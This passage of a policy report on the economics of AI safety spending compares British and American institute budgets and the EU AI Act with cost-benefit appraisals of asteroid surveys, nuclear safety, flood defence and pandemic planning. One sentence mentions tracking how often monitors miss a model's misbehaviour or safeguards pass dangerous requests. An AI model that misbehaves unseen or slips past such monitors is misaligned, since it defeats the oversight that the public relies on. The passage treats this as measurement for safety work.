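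No government appears to have published a business case, impact assessment or value-for-money review for any of these bodies. The obvious British and American sources (spending plans, budget announcements, procurement notices and statements of accountability) give sums, purposes and responsibilities, but apparently no estimate of how much risk the money removes. Britain may well have an unpublished business case, because the permanent secretary who runs the department is personally accountable to Parliament for value for money (DSIT, 2026) and the Green Book applies to significant spending of this kind.

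Ministers have publicly justified AI safety spending on grounds of security and economic growth. When DSIT renamed the British institute in February 2025, it presented the change as a way to strengthen national security while the country gained from AI (DSIT, 2025). HM Treasury justified the October funding in similar terms, adding that protection from AI-enabled threats gives investors confidence. A contract notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, describes the institute's mission as minimising surprise. The value of the information that would reduce surprise depends on what ministers would do differently if they had it.

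American officials put even more weight on commerce. Gates and Szakal justify CAISI's increase first by faster innovation and American dominance over foreign competitors, and then by testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI: two on the adoption of American AI, one on tracking competition with China, and two on security. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding, also appeals to America's technological edge. An economist who appraised CAISI against these aims would mostly estimate extra sales and fewer cyberattacks. A lower chance of catastrophe would be a side benefit that might not affect whether CAISI passed the appraisal.

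### The impact assessment for the EU AI Act

The European Commission published an impact assessment for the AI Act in April 2021. It compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for every AI system, and chose mandatory rules for high-risk uses only. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4%, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complied. It described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights mostly in words, so it gave no benefit-cost ratio.

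The high-risk uses in the 2021 assessment included recruitment, credit scoring and safety parts in machinery, where a bad system harms one person or one group at a time. The Commission's proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and national governments added them during negotiations, including duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The assessment therefore did not estimate the costs or benefits of the part of the law that bears most directly on catastrophe.

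Lawmakers could have used break-even analysis for these duties. Suppose the duties cost developers €500 million a year and Europeans value a statistical life at €2 million. To break even, the duties would have to avert 250 expected deaths a year among 450 million people, which is equivalent to cutting the annual chance that all of them die by about one in 1.8 million. Lawmakers would still have had to judge whether the duties could achieve that.

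### NASA's search for smaller asteroids

NASA has appraised spending to guard against a disaster at least as rare, an asteroid or comet hitting Earth. By 2002 it had made good progress towards finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids and comets wider than a kilometre, and it asked a team of astronomers, engineers and military specialists whether to look for smaller ones. The team's report, *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), is a full cost-benefit analysis.

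The team began with how often impacts happen. Objects wider than a kilometre hit the Earth about once in half a million years, and those just large enough to get through the atmosphere about once in a thousand. Multiplying each rate by the likely damage gave an average of 300 casualties a year worldwide after the existing search ended. Tsunamis accounted for 53% of them, impacts large enough to disrupt the climate for 30%, and smaller impacts on land for 17%. (The tsunami casualties were really a stand-in for damaged property.)

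To price a casualty, the team took an American value of a statistical life, $6.96 million, and scaled it down to $1.6 million in line with average world income. It added $98,000 per person for lost infrastructure, equal to 20 years of world output per head. The yearly loss was then:

300 × ($1.6 million + $0.098 million) = $509 million

To estimate how much of this loss a search could remove, the team simulated 28 combinations of telescopes on the ground and in space, allowing for clouds and moonlight, and compared the simulation with an existing telescope's actual detections. One option, three 4-metre telescopes, would cost $233.5 million, including ten years' operation and a 25% reserve. It would eliminate about 86% of the risk from objects too small to cause a global disaster. The table gives its benefits over ten years as a multiple of its cost.

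| Estimate of the danger | World-average values | American values applied to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest credible | 4.5 | 24 |
| Central | 19 | 91 |
| Highest credible | 77 | 351 |

Estimates of the danger varied by a factor of about 17, and the value placed on a life by a factor of more than four, but the search passed the cost-benefit test under every combination of these assumptions. The lowest ten-year return for any system under any assumption was 2.1.

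One fault a Treasury official would notice is that the team adjusted its figures for inflation but did not discount them further, so a casualty avoided in 2100 counted as much as one avoided in 2010. Without that discounting, the three telescopes appear to return 188 times their cost over a century. At Circular A-94's 7% rate, they would return about 31 times their cost.

The averages also obscure how little the more expensive systems add at first. A single one-metre telescope would have cost $32 million, and the most expensive system in the recommended range $397 million. Over ten years, the additional $365 million brings about $220 million of additional benefit, or 60 cents on the dollar. The additional spending is worthwhile only because a catalogue of asteroids stays useful long after the search ends. Over a century, it returns about $3 on the dollar at a 7% discount rate, which is a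 good return but far below what the headline figures suggest.

NASA's 2003 asteroid study counted an impact as fully avoidable once a telescope had found the object, because it assumed that decades of warning would be enough to deflect it. Nobody had deflected an asteroid at the time, and the study left out the cost of doing so. NASA first changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022. An appraisal of an AI testing laboratory is similar, since the benefit of finding a problem also depends on a later response that somebody else has to pay for.

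A favourable appraisal did not quickly lead to funding. The National Academy of Sciences' *Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* records Congress's mandate to find 90% of the kilometre-wide near-Earth objects. In 2005 Congress extended the goal to objects wider than 140 metres, the size the 2003 team had recommended, with a deadline of 2020. Congress did not provide the new funds this required, and NASA missed the deadline. NASA's *Report of the NEO Science Definition Team* (2017) repeated the appraisal with a comparable method.

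### Nuclear safety and gross disproportion

British nuclear operators must make risks as low as is reasonably practicable. Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator for most workplaces, illustrates the rule with a chemical plant. An explosion there would kill 20 people and injure 340. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At the regulator's value of £1,336,800 per death, the expected loss of life comes to:

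20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684

Injuries, valued at between £300 and £207,200 each, add £2,600, for a total of about £9,300. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the operator would spend no more than that to eliminate the risk. Under the gross disproportion test, the regulator multiplies the benefit by a factor, seldom above ten, so the operator might have to spend up to £93,000. For nuclear power, the chief inspector at the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor suggested factors ranging from about two, where the risk to the public was low, to about ten, where it was high.

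The factor makes sense because the operator creates the danger and profits from it, while workers and neighbours bear it. The same reasoning could apply to AI developers. If a company could remove a 1 in 10 million chance of a disaster that would kill everyone in Britain, the expected benefit would be seven lives, or £14 million. With a factor of ten, the company could refuse to do the work only if it cost more than £140 million. This reasoning does not apply to public spending, because taxpayers did not create the risk and the money has other uses.

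Engineers estimate how often a chemical plant or reactor will have an accident expected only once in 100,000 years from the failure rates of its parts, because the parts fail often enough to count and the accidents do not. If a pump and its backup each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail together once in a million, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, because one event can disable both. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators.

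AI laboratories could start collecting similar failure records, such as how often a safeguard lets through a dangerous request or a monitor misses a model's misbehaviour. These failure rates would be less stable than a pump's, since attackers search for failures and each new model changes the system. There is also no agreed list of the ways an AI catastrophe could happen, so an engineer would not know which failure rates to multiply.

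### Floods, pandemics and terrorism

Flood defence is the easiest of these cases to appraise. If a flood with a 1% chance each year would do £200 million of damage, the expected loss is £2 million a year. A wall that prevented it for 60 years would be worth about £56 million at the discount rates that Freeman and Groom recommend. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out the best height for a dike, at which the next centimetre costs as much as it saves. Jones calculated the best AI safety budget in much the same way, but he had to assume how quickly the risk falls as spending rises, whereas van Dantzig could use decades of water-level records to estimate how quickly the danger falls as a dike gets higher.

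Fewer appraisals exist for pandemic programmes. In 2021 the White House proposed a pandemic preparedness plan that would have cost $65 billion over seven to ten years. It calculated that if a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 happens every 20 years, the United States loses an average of $800 billion a year ($16 trillion ÷ 20). With its cost spread over ten years, the plan would break even if it prevented 0.8% of that loss. If such a pandemic happens once a century, the rate that Shulman and Thornley use, the plan would have to prevent about 4%. Both figures look achievable for a programme that speeds up vaccines, but Congress did not fund most of the plan.

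Counter-terrorism is the closest comparison for appraising AI safety, because Homeland Security officials seldom know how many attacks a security rule stops, though they do at least have a record of past attacks.

| Danger | Evidence on how often it happens | Evidence on what spending achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Telescope surveys and craters | Share of objects found |
| Floods | Decades of water levels | Height and strength of defences |
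| Nuclear accidents | Failure rates of individual parts | Tests of backup systems |
| Pandemics | A few outbreaks a century | Speed of detection and vaccines |
| Terrorism | Past attacks, though attackers adapt | Very little |
| AI catastrophe | Expert opinion | Faults found and repaired |

Every other row has at least a rough figure for how often the catastrophe happens, but AI safety has none. AI safety also lacks an estimate of how much risk the work would remove, and this second gap weakens an appraisal more. NASA's team could be wrong about the danger by a factor of 17 and still recommend the search, because it knew fairly well what the telescopes would find. A count of repaired faults is a start, but nobody can yet convert it into a share of the risk removed, as NASA could with its catalogue.

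### Actual budgets beside the estimates

The table shows how much each budget would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills everyone in the country to break even. The calculations use a value of £2 million per death prevented for Britain and $11.8 million for the United States, with populations of 70 million and 340 million.

| Yearly budget | Cost per resident | Expected deaths to avert each year | Cut in the chance of disaster |
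|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, £60 million | 86p | 30 | 4 in 10 million |
| UK institute, £100 million | £1.43 | 50 | 7 in 10 million |
| CAISI, $11 million | 3 cents | 0.9 | 3 in a billion |
| CAISI, $28 million | 8 cents | 2.4 | 7 in a billion |

Spending £100 million a year for ten years gives a switching value of 7 in a million, as in the worked example. CAISI's threshold is about a hundred times lower than the British institute's because its budget is smaller, the US has more people and American officials place a higher value on a life. At 7 in a billion, hardly anyone could show whether the money was well spent or wasted. CAISI could pass a cost-benefit test more convincingly on smaller benefits, such as preventing cyberattacks.

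Both institutes' budgets are tiny compared with the economists' figures. Jones argues that spending 1% of American GDP is justified in most of his scenarios. That is about 11,000 times the $28 million requested for CAISI. When his model is recalculated with consistent units, the smallest positive budget is $27 billion a year, still nearly 1,000 times the CAISI request. Britain's £100 million would be about 0.003% of its GDP.

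These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the gap, because other agencies, research councils and companies also pay for safety work, and the October package for AI security totalled £415 million. The gap is also weak evidence of underspending, because Jones's baseline supports a budget of zero once the units match. The low thresholds in the table are stronger evidence. A government that thought its institute had even a modest effect on the risk would want to know whether another £50 million would achieve as much as the last, but none appears to have published an answer.

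### Why budgets stay small

A department works within a fixed total, so its officials can spend more on one programme only by cutting another. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* places the institute's £240 million for 2026 to 2030 inside a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan, which also covers a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity and up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI. More money for testing would have to come from projects like these, which companies and universities are asking for. DSIT's spending limits for 2025/26 were about £15.7 billion, and the institute's £66 million was only 0.4% of that.

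The institute also cannot use a better benefit-cost ratio to win money from other departments, because the Treasury does not allow comparisons of these ratios across different objectives.

Governments set budgets for periods that are short compared with the period of danger. Britain's current plans end in 2030, and CAISI depends on a new vote of Congress every year. A laboratory that cannot promise a job beyond the next vote will struggle to hire people whom AI companies also want. Britain's fiscal rules also favour the short term. According to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government met its rule on day-to-day borrowing with £15 billion to spare for 2029/30 and funded every new policy in full over the forecast period. An extra £100 million for the institute would enter that forecast as a cost from its first year, but the forecast does not include the disaster the money might prevent,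 so preventing it would not count as a saving.

Governments can also hold programmes to account more easily for their costs than for their benefits. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a requirement for agencies to report any programme that overruns its budget by more than 10%. Nobody could write an equivalent rule for programmes that reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than expected, because the shortfall would not be visible.

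The benefits of AI safety work also do not clearly fall to any one department or group of voters. If the British institute prevented an attack with an engineered virus, the health service would avoid most of the immediate cost and the police and armed forces some of the rest. DSIT would have paid for the work but would see no saving in its own accounts. In the United States, members of Congress can direct money to named projects, often in their own districts. In 2026 such projects received $663 million of NIST's budget, more than sixty times CAISI's share. A member who secures a new laboratory can be thanked by the university's president, while the benefits of a safer AI system are spread over 340 million people who will never know whether they needed it.

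Political attention can overcome these obstacles for a time. The extra £120 million in October equalled half the institute's four-year settlement, and ministers found it between spending reviews. But an increase that depends on political attention can come too late to be most useful.
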